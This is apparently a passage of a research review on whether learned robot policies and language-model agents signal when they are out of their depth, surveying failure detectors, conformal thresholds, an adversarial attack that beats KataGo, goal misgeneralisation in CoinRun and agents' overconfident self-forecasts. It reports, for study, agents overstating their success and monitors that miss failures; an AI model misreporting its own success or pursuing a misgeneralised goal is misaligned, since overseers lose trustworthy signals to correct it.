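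How quickly an agent recovers does not show whether it signals that its model is wrong. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the world's dynamics stay fixed, so it includes no test for whether they have changed. If a planner with monitors detects more changes than a policy without them, the monitors may explain the whole difference. A fair test would give both agents a detector, expose them to the same changes, and record detections, false alarms, delay and later performance. Such tests appear to be rare, and neither the *Monopoly* figures nor the argument about recovery can replace them.

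A learned policy can have a monitor of this kind. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) pairs a neural policy with a separate set of learned rules that predict the effects of actions. The policy chooses each action, and the system compares the result with the rules' prediction. It reports a change when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. The system can detect a mismatch because it has a model that makes predictions, whether a person wrote that model or an algorithm learned it. A planner needs such a model to plan, but a policy can act without one, so its designers have to decide to add it.

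## Why does a learned policy keep acting outside its training distribution?

A planner can stop when it finds no way to reach the goal in its model, but a learned policy needs only an observation to produce an action. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested this on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural policies that turn camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction into movements. They gave six of these policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, where the robot should have waited. All six moved the arm in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed a task nobody had requested, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

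The policies' training data contains no examples of waiting. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

### From an input to an action

A VLA policy goes through the same steps whether or not the situation is familiar.

1. The software converts the images, joint positions and instruction into arrays of numbers. A picture from a dirty lens and an empty instruction both convert without difficulty.
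2. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, layer by layer.
3. The output layer turns the result into a movement. OpenVLA, as Godwin explains in *CalVLA* (2026), divides each of seven aspects of the movement into bins, gives every bin a probability and takes the most probable one. Other policies, such as π0.5, start with random noise and adjust it repeatedly until it forms a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk.
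4. The robot carries out the movement, and the cycle starts again with a new observation.

None of these steps compares the input with the training data. An image of the wrong size would cause an error, but that only checks the format. Training doesn't add a comparison either, since it only adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the demonstrated movements on the training inputs. The same weights then determine the network's output on unfamiliar inputs, where training never penalised bad outputs.

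A much simpler policy shows why a policy can always produce a movement, even in an unfamiliar situation. The program in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) stores about 137,000 moments from 1,693 robot demonstrations. For each new observation, it finds the most similar stored moments and blends the movements that followed them, giving closer matches more weight. There is always a closest match, however poor. The weights add up to one, so if every match became worse by the same amount, the program would produce the same movement. Even so, the best version without any training succeeded in 91.7% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks.

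Developers can add examples of standing still to the training data, but what the policy learns may not extend far beyond them. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text, made standing still the correct response to it, and retrained the policy. In 1,800 episodes with such text, the three resulting versions never completed a task, although the arm often drifted. When the instruction made sense but was impossible because it named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three versions moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

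### Confidence far from the data

A policy that outputs probabilities might at least be expected to spread them evenly when it meets something strange. The usual output layer, called a softmax, turns the score zᵢ of each option into a probability:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

Suppose a delivery policy chooses between a van and a truck according to a parcel's weight w, in hundreds of kilograms. No parcel in its training data weighed more than 400 kg, and training has given the van a score of 2 − w and the truck a score of w − 2. (The numbers are invented.)

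| Parcel | Van score | Truck score | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 | −1 | Van | 88% |
| 300 kg | −1 | 1 | Truck | 88% |
| 1,000 kg | −8 | 8 | Truck | 99.99999% |
| 5,000 kg | −48 | 48 | Truck | Even closer to 100% |

When a learned policy assigns a load to a truck, the probability it gives its choice depends only on the gap between the trucks' scores. That gap keeps growing as loads get heavier than any in the training data. The policy is therefore more confident about a five-tonne load than about the loads it was trained on, even if no truck in the fleet can carry five tonnes.

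Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of real networks behaves this way. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region it never leaves, and each score then changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading scores rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the top probability approaches 100%.

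The theorem applies to inputs that can grow indefinitely. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that images can't produce arbitrarily high confidence, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Images can still produce misleadingly high confidence, and Hein and colleagues needed a special training method to reduce it.

However, according to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. The drift fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that networks tend to assign lower probabilities to their predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The 2023 result is compatible with the proof by Hein and colleagues, because the proof covers an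 extreme limit and the later paper describes a tendency under less extreme changes.

If a policy falls back on a constant output, whether that output is cautious depends on the training data. If half the parcels went by van, the best guess without using the input is 50% for each vehicle, which looks suitably unsure. If 95% went by van, it is 95% van. For a policy that outputs a steering angle and learns by minimising squared error, the best such guess is the average angle. If half the demonstrations passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average could steer straight into it.

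Many robot policies don't output probabilities, so the robot's controller receives only a movement, with no confidence estimate. *VLAConf* (2026) notes that methods which read confidence from action probabilities can't be used on the π0.5 model it tested, because the model's actions are continuous numbers.

### Perturbation tests of robot policies

VLA policies now score close to 100% on LIBERO's standard tasks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists results from 97.1% to 98.6%. But the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks, so several groups have changed the scenes and measured success again.

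*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved, replaced or removed objects and gave the robot nonsensical instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change, including new camera angles and starting positions for the arm. Grachev and colleagues later ran nine public policies on 420 of those variants. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, recorded 93,800 attempts by seven policies. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths and compared each run with an undisturbed run of the same task.

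| Test | What changed | Normal success | Success after the change | Signal in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Object positions, in one group of tasks | Over 90% | OpenVLA and π0: 0%; π0.5: 38% | None seen in examples: movements stayed nearly the same |
| Fei and colleagues | Camera angle | OpenVLA-OFT: 97.1%; π0: 94.2% | 59.7%; 15.8% | Not measured |
| Fei and colleagues | Arm's starting position | OpenVLA-OFT: 97.1%; π0: 94.2% | 37.2%; 6.6% | Not measured |
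| Grachev and colleagues | All seven kinds from LIBERO-Plus | π0.5: 97.7%; π0-FAST: 90.6% | 85.5%; 25.7% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | 22 kinds of disturbance | 79% to 97% | 40% to 63% | Not measured |

Some newer policies are much more robust than older ones. π0.5 lost only 12 percentage points in Grachev and colleagues' tests, though it lost 34 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Trained versions of the same design can also differ widely. π0-FAST averaged 63% across seven kinds of change in the original LIBERO-Plus results, while the public version that Grachev and colleagues used averaged 25.7% across the same seven. A high score on familiar tasks poorly predicts either average.

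Most of these tests counted successes, so they show that policies fail when conditions change but not whether anything signaled the failures. Zhou and colleagues came closer to answering this by examining the robot's movements. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm moved almost as it had before, reaching for the bottle's usual place and closing the gripper on air.

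Godwin tested whether OpenVLA's probabilities could predict failure. In 100 test attempts on LIBERO, the policy succeeded 58 times. He measured how often a failed attempt had lower confidence than a successful one, taking each attempt's confidence from its least certain aspect of movement. Guessing would score 0.5, and OpenVLA's confidence scored 0.4485, so it was useless for picking out failures. He tested only this policy. He did not change the scenes, so confidence was uninformative even under normal conditions. Retraining the policy on its own successes and failures raised the score to about 0.73, but successes fell from 58 to an average of 55.

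A policy's network may contain signs of uncertainty that don't show in its actions. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the uncertainty in π0.5's movements while the model was still generating them from noise. Uncertainty was higher in the later stages of failed attempts than in successful ones. Measuring it tripled the time needed to produce an action chunk, from 68 to 204 milliseconds. The measurement was used to set how soon the robot observed the scene again, so the robot kept acting even when uncertainty was very high.

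### How one error leads to the next

Each movement a robot makes changes what it sees next, so its mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's. If the arm nudges a cup while reaching for it, the next image shows the cup in a position that may not appear in any demonstration. Skilled human demonstrators rarely nudge the cup, so the data contain few examples of what to do next, and the policy is likely to make another mistake.

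Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a policy that imitates an expert errs with probability ε on each step while it remains in situations the expert would encounter. If it can always recover immediately, it makes εT errors on average over T steps. If errors lead to further errors, the expected total can grow in proportion to εT².

A policy that errs on 1% of steps and recovers at once makes, on average, 0.1 errors in a 10-step task and one error in a 100-step task. If it never recovers after its first error, it spends an average of about 0.5 steps off course in the short task and 37 in the long one, so a task ten times as long produces about 70 times as many bad steps. Never recovering is close to the worst case, since many real mistakes are harmless or easy to correct. Developers can also collect demonstrations that start from the policy's own mistakes, an approach Ross,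 Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011.

Action chunks can make recovery slower, because a robot that carries out ten movements before looking again may push a cup further away with each one. Agia notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) that a build-up of small errors is also hard to detect by examining observations one at a time, because the failure comes from a series of related errors and each observation may look normal on its own.

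### Breakdown, decline and the wrong goal

Some failures of learned policies are much easier to notice than others. The easiest to notice are visible breakdowns. For example, Agia describes policies that switch between conflicting plans from one moment to the next, which can make a robot jerk about or hit its surroundings.

A policy can become less reliable gradually as conditions move away from its training data. When Ben-Ami and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.8% to 54.7%, 34.0% and finally 10.2%. An operator who keeps records could notice such a trend before it became serious, although one failed attempt would be little evidence of it. But the decline isn't always gradual. In tests by Chen and colleagues, increasing motion blur reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 60.5%, 28.6% and then 2.2% of its normal level. Adding distracting text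 to the instruction reduced it to 0.5% of normal at the mildest setting.

The hardest failure to notice is skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

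Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels improved the agent's behaviour considerably. A person watching the original agent would see a competent player, and would notice the failure only if they knew that the coin was the goal.

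VLA policies show a similar pattern. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the arrangement of objects reveals which one the robot has to pick up, so a policy can succeed in training without using the instruction. In a test cited by Jang and colleagues, researchers changed the object named in those instructions, and four recent policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In another group, all ten tasks share one kitchen layout, and only the instruction distinguishes them. Two policies had learned to use the instruction there, where training made it necessary, and completed a newly assigned task in 92% and 96% of episodes.

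These results suggest that many wrong-goal failures come from the choice of training data and that better data can prevent them. But someone has to notice in advance that two goals coincide in the training data. Someone writing a planner by hand has to notice missing preconditions in a similar way, but a reader can at least inspect the planner's stated goal.

### KataGo's estimate of its own chances

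A program can also have the right goal but a badly wrong estimate of how well it is doing. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It continually estimates its chance of winning, which gives it a kind of internal warning that most robot policies lack.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play. This attack does not rely on a technicality in the scoring rules, unlike a different attack described in an early version of the work. The program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chances stayed very high until shortly before the capture, when it was too late to save the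 stones.

Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program, so KataGo's overall skill did not reveal this gap. More search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it, partly because the search relies on the same network to judge positions. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defenses for Go programs, and new attacks defeated all three.

An opponent deliberately sought out these positions, so the win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo misjudges ordinary games. It does show that a program's confidence can be wrong in the same positions where it plays badly. The move and the estimate of who is winning both depend on what the network learned, so if it never learned to recognise a doomed ring of stones, both will be wrong.

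### Failing quietly or in plain view

When a robot running a learned policy drops a cup, anyone in the room will notice, but the failure is silent to other programs because the policy sends no error they could act on.

A visible failure is useful only if someone is there to see it and knows what the robot was meant to do. *OGAM* (2026) describes 87 episodes in which researchers gave OpenVLA new instructions. The policy completed none of the 24 that were feasible, and in 43 episodes it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Thirteen episodes created unrequested hazards. The robot tipped over wine bottles, which an onlooker would see. When told to put a rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended, which someone in the next room might not notice for some time.

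In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight policies instructions that contradicted themselves or the scene. Completion of the original task fell by at least 17 percentage points for every policy, and by 56 for OpenVLA. A robot that fails to complete an impossible task can appear to have refused it, so these figures alone might suggest that the policies recognised the problem.

Refusal and failure both leave the task undone, and neither produces an error message, so an observer has to watch what the robot's arm does to tell them apart. Hou and colleagues therefore compared each run with one in which the same policy had received a valid instruction and succeeded. In the runs that failed, the robots often still headed for the original object, and their first 20 movements closely resembled those of the successful run. The researchers call this "Failed Persistence". Telling the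 policies to check the instruction first and hold back if it made no sense did not reliably help.

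## Can a learned policy signal that it is out of its depth?

A learned policy does not compare its inputs with its training data, but a separate program can do so and raise an alarm. Researchers have built such detectors for batches of inputs, single inputs and whole robot runs. Most learn from examples what normal operation looks like, so they can miss failures and raise false alarms.

### Testing a batch of inputs

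Rabanser and colleagues tested ways to detect when a classifier's input images no longer come from its training distribution. An image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, too many for statistical tests to work well on all at once, so the most successful method uses the classifier itself to reduce each image to a few numbers.

1. Train a classifier on the original data. For handwritten digits, it turns each image into ten probabilities, one per digit.
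2. Run the classifier on some original images that it did not see in training, and on the new images.
3. For each digit, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test finds, for every value z, the share of probabilities at or below z in each set, and takes the largest gap between the two shares:

   Z = max over z of |F_original(z) − F_new(z)|

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets come from the same distribution. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, the program applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5% or less, the program raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.5%.

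The test doesn't need labels for the new images, so it can run while the classifier is in use. The researchers tried it on digits and small colour photographs that they had changed in ten ways, for instance by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class.

| New images in the batch | All changes detected | Large changes detected | Small changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 32% | 0% |
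| 50 | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| 100 | 47% | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 96% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 100% | 54% |

Changes that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. When 10% of the new images had changed, the test detected the change in 25% of cases when given 100 images and in 54% when given 1,000.

The method doesn't work on a single input because it compares two distributions, and one image gives only one value per digit. When the test raises an alarm, it also doesn't identify which images are unusual. To find them, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second network to distinguish new images from old ones, then showing a person the images it most confidently labels as new.

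Batch tests are better suited to supervising a system than to stopping a particular action. If mud covers a delivery robot's camera, the robot may act on dozens of bad images before the test detects a problem. Consecutive camera images are also nearly identical, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 unrelated photographs. Rabanser and colleagues left the problem of related images to later work.

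The test also depends on the quality of the classifier. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, proved that for some changes in the mix of classes, the test becomes less sensitive as the classifier becomes less accurate. In experiments on 21 datasets, they found the same tendency for other kinds of change.

They also showed that the Bonferroni correction can be too cautious. If there are only two classes, their probabilities add up to one, so the two tests are the same test. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate of 5% by two then lowers the actual rate to 2.5% and makes real changes harder to detect. To correct this, they run the test 100 times on random splits of the original data, where nothing has changed, and choose the p-value cutoff that produces alarms in 5% of those runs.

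### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

A rejection threshold judges one case at a time, handing it to a person if its confidence score is too low. Research on such thresholds, called selective prediction, describes their effect with two numbers:

answer rate = cases the agent acts on / all cases

error rate = failures among the cases it acts on / cases it acts on

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, and it also lowers the error rate if low scores tend to go with failures. The hypothetical learned policy that attempted 1,000 deliveries and failed 150 shows this trade-off. The last row adds a stricter threshold, also with hypothetical figures.

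| Answer rate | Failures among attempted tasks | Error rate | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 15% | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | 10% | 220 |
| 40% | 20 | 5% | 470 |

Lowering the answer rate from 70% to 40% prevents 50 failures at the price of 250 more needless refusals.

OpenVLA's confidence could not pick out likely failures in Godwin's test, so a stricter threshold would not have helped there.

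### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a bounded false-alarm rate. It works with any score meant to be higher when something is wrong, such as the distance between a robot's observations and those in its training data. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs that weren't used to design the score.

1. Give each of the 99 runs a score.
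2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th score as the threshold, and raise an alarm if a new run scores higher.

If the next successful run comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. For n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

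The argument holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution, even for small samples, but a 5% bound requires at least 19 successful runs. With ten, the highest usable threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the next successful run has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding it.

The bound also doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would satisfy the bound but miss 95% of the failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing the detection of failures would also require data from failed runs.

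The bound depends on new successful runs resembling those used to set the threshold. Engineers can often arrange this in a laboratory, but an alarm for unfamiliar conditions has to work even when new successful runs differ from the earlier ones.

### Learning from successful runs

A robot's observation may look normal on its own even though the run as a whole is going badly, so some detectors follow the entire run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed one called FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* It learns only from successful runs, because a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. A robot putting a square nut on a peg, for example, may drop the nut early or late, leave it tilted, or never pick it up.

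FAIL-Detect gives the robot a score at each step. Of the several kinds of score tested, the most consistent was logpZO. It uses a network trained on observations from successful demonstrations to turn each observation into random noise of a standard size. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce numbers unusually far from zero, and the score is the sum of their squares.

The threshold varies during the run, since a score that is normal when the gripper closes may be suspicious while the arm is still approaching. The program calculates the average score at each moment from one group of successful runs, then finds the furthest that each run in a second successful group rises above that average. Conformal prediction uses these results to set the width of the permitted band so that a new successful run should stay inside it throughout with 95% probability.

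Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 cm during the run. In the folding task, they pulled the towel away after the first fold or started with it crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula. In the spill task, they supplied a green towel when the training towels had been white or grey.

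Using the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing would achieve 50%. The 76% and 74% figures are somewhat optimistic because a user would have to choose a score in advance. On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have finished, which often leaves time to stop the robot.

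### Checking consistency and progress

Agia and colleagues' Sentinel combines two monitors. The first, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour. A policy might predict 16 movements, carry out eight, then take a new observation and predict another 16. The last eight movements of the old prediction cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, and a policy with a steady plan should produce similar movements in both.

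Two predictions can also differ because the task can be done well in several ways. STAC therefore draws many predictions at each step and measures how much the two distributions differ, rather than comparing two individual movements. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set so that about 95% of earlier successful runs stay below it.

A policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place can pass this check. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model judges whether the robot is making adequate progress. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm.

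Agia tested the monitors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training data and in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The table also includes a simpler detector that compares the policy's internal encoding of its observations with encodings from successful runs.

| Detector | Familiar boxes: failures caught | Familiar boxes: false alarms | Unfamiliar boxes: failures caught | Unfamiliar boxes: false alarms |
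|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to successful runs | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-4o watching video | 100% | 11% | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel (both monitors) | 100% | 14% | 100% | 10% |

These unfamiliar boxes mostly caused erratic behaviour, which STAC is suited to detecting. On changes that mainly caused a lack of progress, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, while Sentinel, which adds a second monitor, caught 93%. Every additional monitor brings false alarms, and this one raised the false-alarm rate by 7%.

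On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Its alarms came after an average of 9.6 seconds, compared with 12.9 seconds for the language model alone. At the time of the study, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Agia considers this delay acceptable for a robot that is making no progress, but it would be too slow for one about to hit something.

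Xu and colleagues found STAC much slower in their own tests, which left out the language model. On the simulated nut task, a successful run took 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms came after 352. STAC's single fixed threshold has to allow for the differences that build up over an entire successful run, so an early problem can take a long time to exceed it. When Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time, the alarms came after 119 steps. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step to draw and compare 256 predictions, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds.

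All these detection times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the alarm took after something went wrong. With an average of 9.6 seconds, the alarms could have been prompt or slow, depending on when the mistakes happened. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

### False alarms in new conditions

Xu and colleagues' experiments on the real robot showed the weakness in the conformal guarantee. When they set the threshold from runs in familiar conditions and then changed the starting conditions, most detectors got worse. Some raised an alarm on nearly every run, including the successful ones.

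Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but someone must then collect those runs in every new environment. Only 12 to 23 successful runs were available for setting the width of each band. Xu and colleagues add that many successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were slow or jerky, so a user might want an alarm for some of them anyway.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tried to prepare a detector for changes before they happen. It built on SAFE, an earlier detector that trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA policy's internal activity. Unlike FAIL-Detect, SAFE learns from both successful and failed runs. SAFECAST added objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, and reran the policy, then used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

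They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The results below are averages over nine thresholds. The first column of scores is for a program that predicts failure every time.

| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
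| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real robot both scored lower than the program that always predicts failure. That program would be useless in practice, since it would stop every successful run, but it scores well on F1 because more than half of the π0 runs on the real robot failed. Averaging the detectors' scores over all nine thresholds may also hide one that works well. Still, the real-robot tests included new tasks, new objects and different lighting, and the low scores suggest that varying the training runs does not fully prepare a detector for changes of that size.

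### Unfamiliar is not the same as incompetent

Many detectors measure how unusual a situation is, but users want to know whether the agent will fail. The box-closing results show that the first can be a poor guide to the second. The similarity-based detector caught only a quarter of the failures with familiar boxes, because the robot's observations still looked like those in successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, it raised an alarm on every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded.

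Rabanser and colleagues found harmless changes too. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles spanning half a full turn and tested it on photographs from the other half. The batch test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The test even detected a real but harmless difference in the standard split of a well-known set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training images lean slightly more to the right than those in the test images.

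One proposed way to separate harmful changes from harmless ones is to take the new images that look least like the old ones, ask a person to label them, and check the classifier's answers against those labels. This approximated the classifier's accuracy on the new data with only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images labelled. But a robot in the middle of a task can't wait for a person to label images.

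Other detectors look more directly for signs of failure. STAC did well with unfamiliar boxes because it measures whether the policy's movements are consistent, which they can be even in an unfamiliar setting. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses unfamiliarity as one of several clues. It estimates whether a run will fail from the type of change, which it predicts from the first image and the instruction, and from features of the robot's movements and of the policy's internal activity. Its formula adds the movements and the internal activity as separate terms, so an engineer can see which of them raised the estimate.

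### Why detection needs assumptions

More data and better networks may improve these detectors, but there are mathematical limits on what any detector can learn from familiar examples alone. Suppose a delivery policy's training data include parcels of 210 kg and 230 kg but none of 220 kg. Parcels of 220 kg might be ordinary ones that happened not to appear, or a new kind that the policy has never handled. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector that learns only from them must classify 220 kg parcels the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

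Fang, Li and colleagues made this kind of argument precise in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends results they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable for a set of possible worlds if a single algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the best achievable error rate in each of them. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the set includes every possible world, because unfamiliar inputs can then overlap with familiar ones.

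Fang and colleagues proved that even when overlap is ruled out, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it helps little in practice. They also identified more favourable cases, such as images whose subject and style clearly differ from anything in training. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

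*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies which further assumptions make detection possible. One is that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. For example, if every unfamiliar parcel differs in weight from every ordinary one by more than 20 kg, a detector can accept any parcel within 20 kg of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar parcel, and its false alarms will become rarer as it sees more examples.

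If the spread of familiar inputs is also limited, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the algorithm still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case. Someone also has to supply the 20 kg figure, because the training data contain no unfamiliar parcels to learn it from. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks' data have convenient properties of this kind.

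These theorems are about recognising unfamiliar inputs. Even a detector that recognised them perfectly would miss failures in familiar situations and raise alarms in unfamiliar ones that the policy could handle.

### Measuring an estimated boundary

A learned policy with a detector can therefore signal that it is out of its depth, but the detector's boundary between what the policy can and can't handle is an estimate. Engineers can measure the estimate's accuracy by running the policy in known conditions and counting missed failures and false alarms. Sentinel's results on the chair task are such measurements.

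A detector that catches all ten failures in a test could still have a true detection rate of only about 70%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of failures, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions tested, so a new warehouse or camera could require another test.

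## Do language-model agents report their own failures?

A robot policy outputs only movements, so it needs a separate detector to signal a failure. An agent built on a language model outputs text and can write "I cannot do this". But it generates that sentence the same way as any other, so the agent may not write it when a task is beyond its abilities.

A language-model agent could forecast its chance of success before it starts, recognise that a task is impossible and stop, or report afterwards that the work failed. An agent may do well at one of these and badly at another. Most of the evidence comes from recent preprints.

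### Forecasting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

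Both findings can be true because overconfidence and discrimination are measured differently. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Discrimination depends only on how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the kind of score Godwin used to test OpenVLA's confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

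Suppose an agent forecasts a 95% chance of success for two deliveries that succeed and 85% for two that fail. Its AUROC is 1, but its average forecast is 90% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. A company that knew this pattern could treat any forecast below 90% as a warning. An agent that forecast 50% for all four deliveries would not be overconfident, but its forecasts would not help the company decide which deliveries to attempt.

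Barkan and his co-authors also tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money, although it became no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

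*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the first agent's probability of success before the work began, while it was under way, and after reviewing the result.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review | AUROC before starting | AUROC after review |
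|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

In reviews of finished work, Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap, estimating a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Its forecasts before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to mark some tasks as riskier than others.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing the finished work than after, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a solution that looked sound, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

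Doubts that appeared during the work were not much use for predicting failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, but it fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded than in those that failed.

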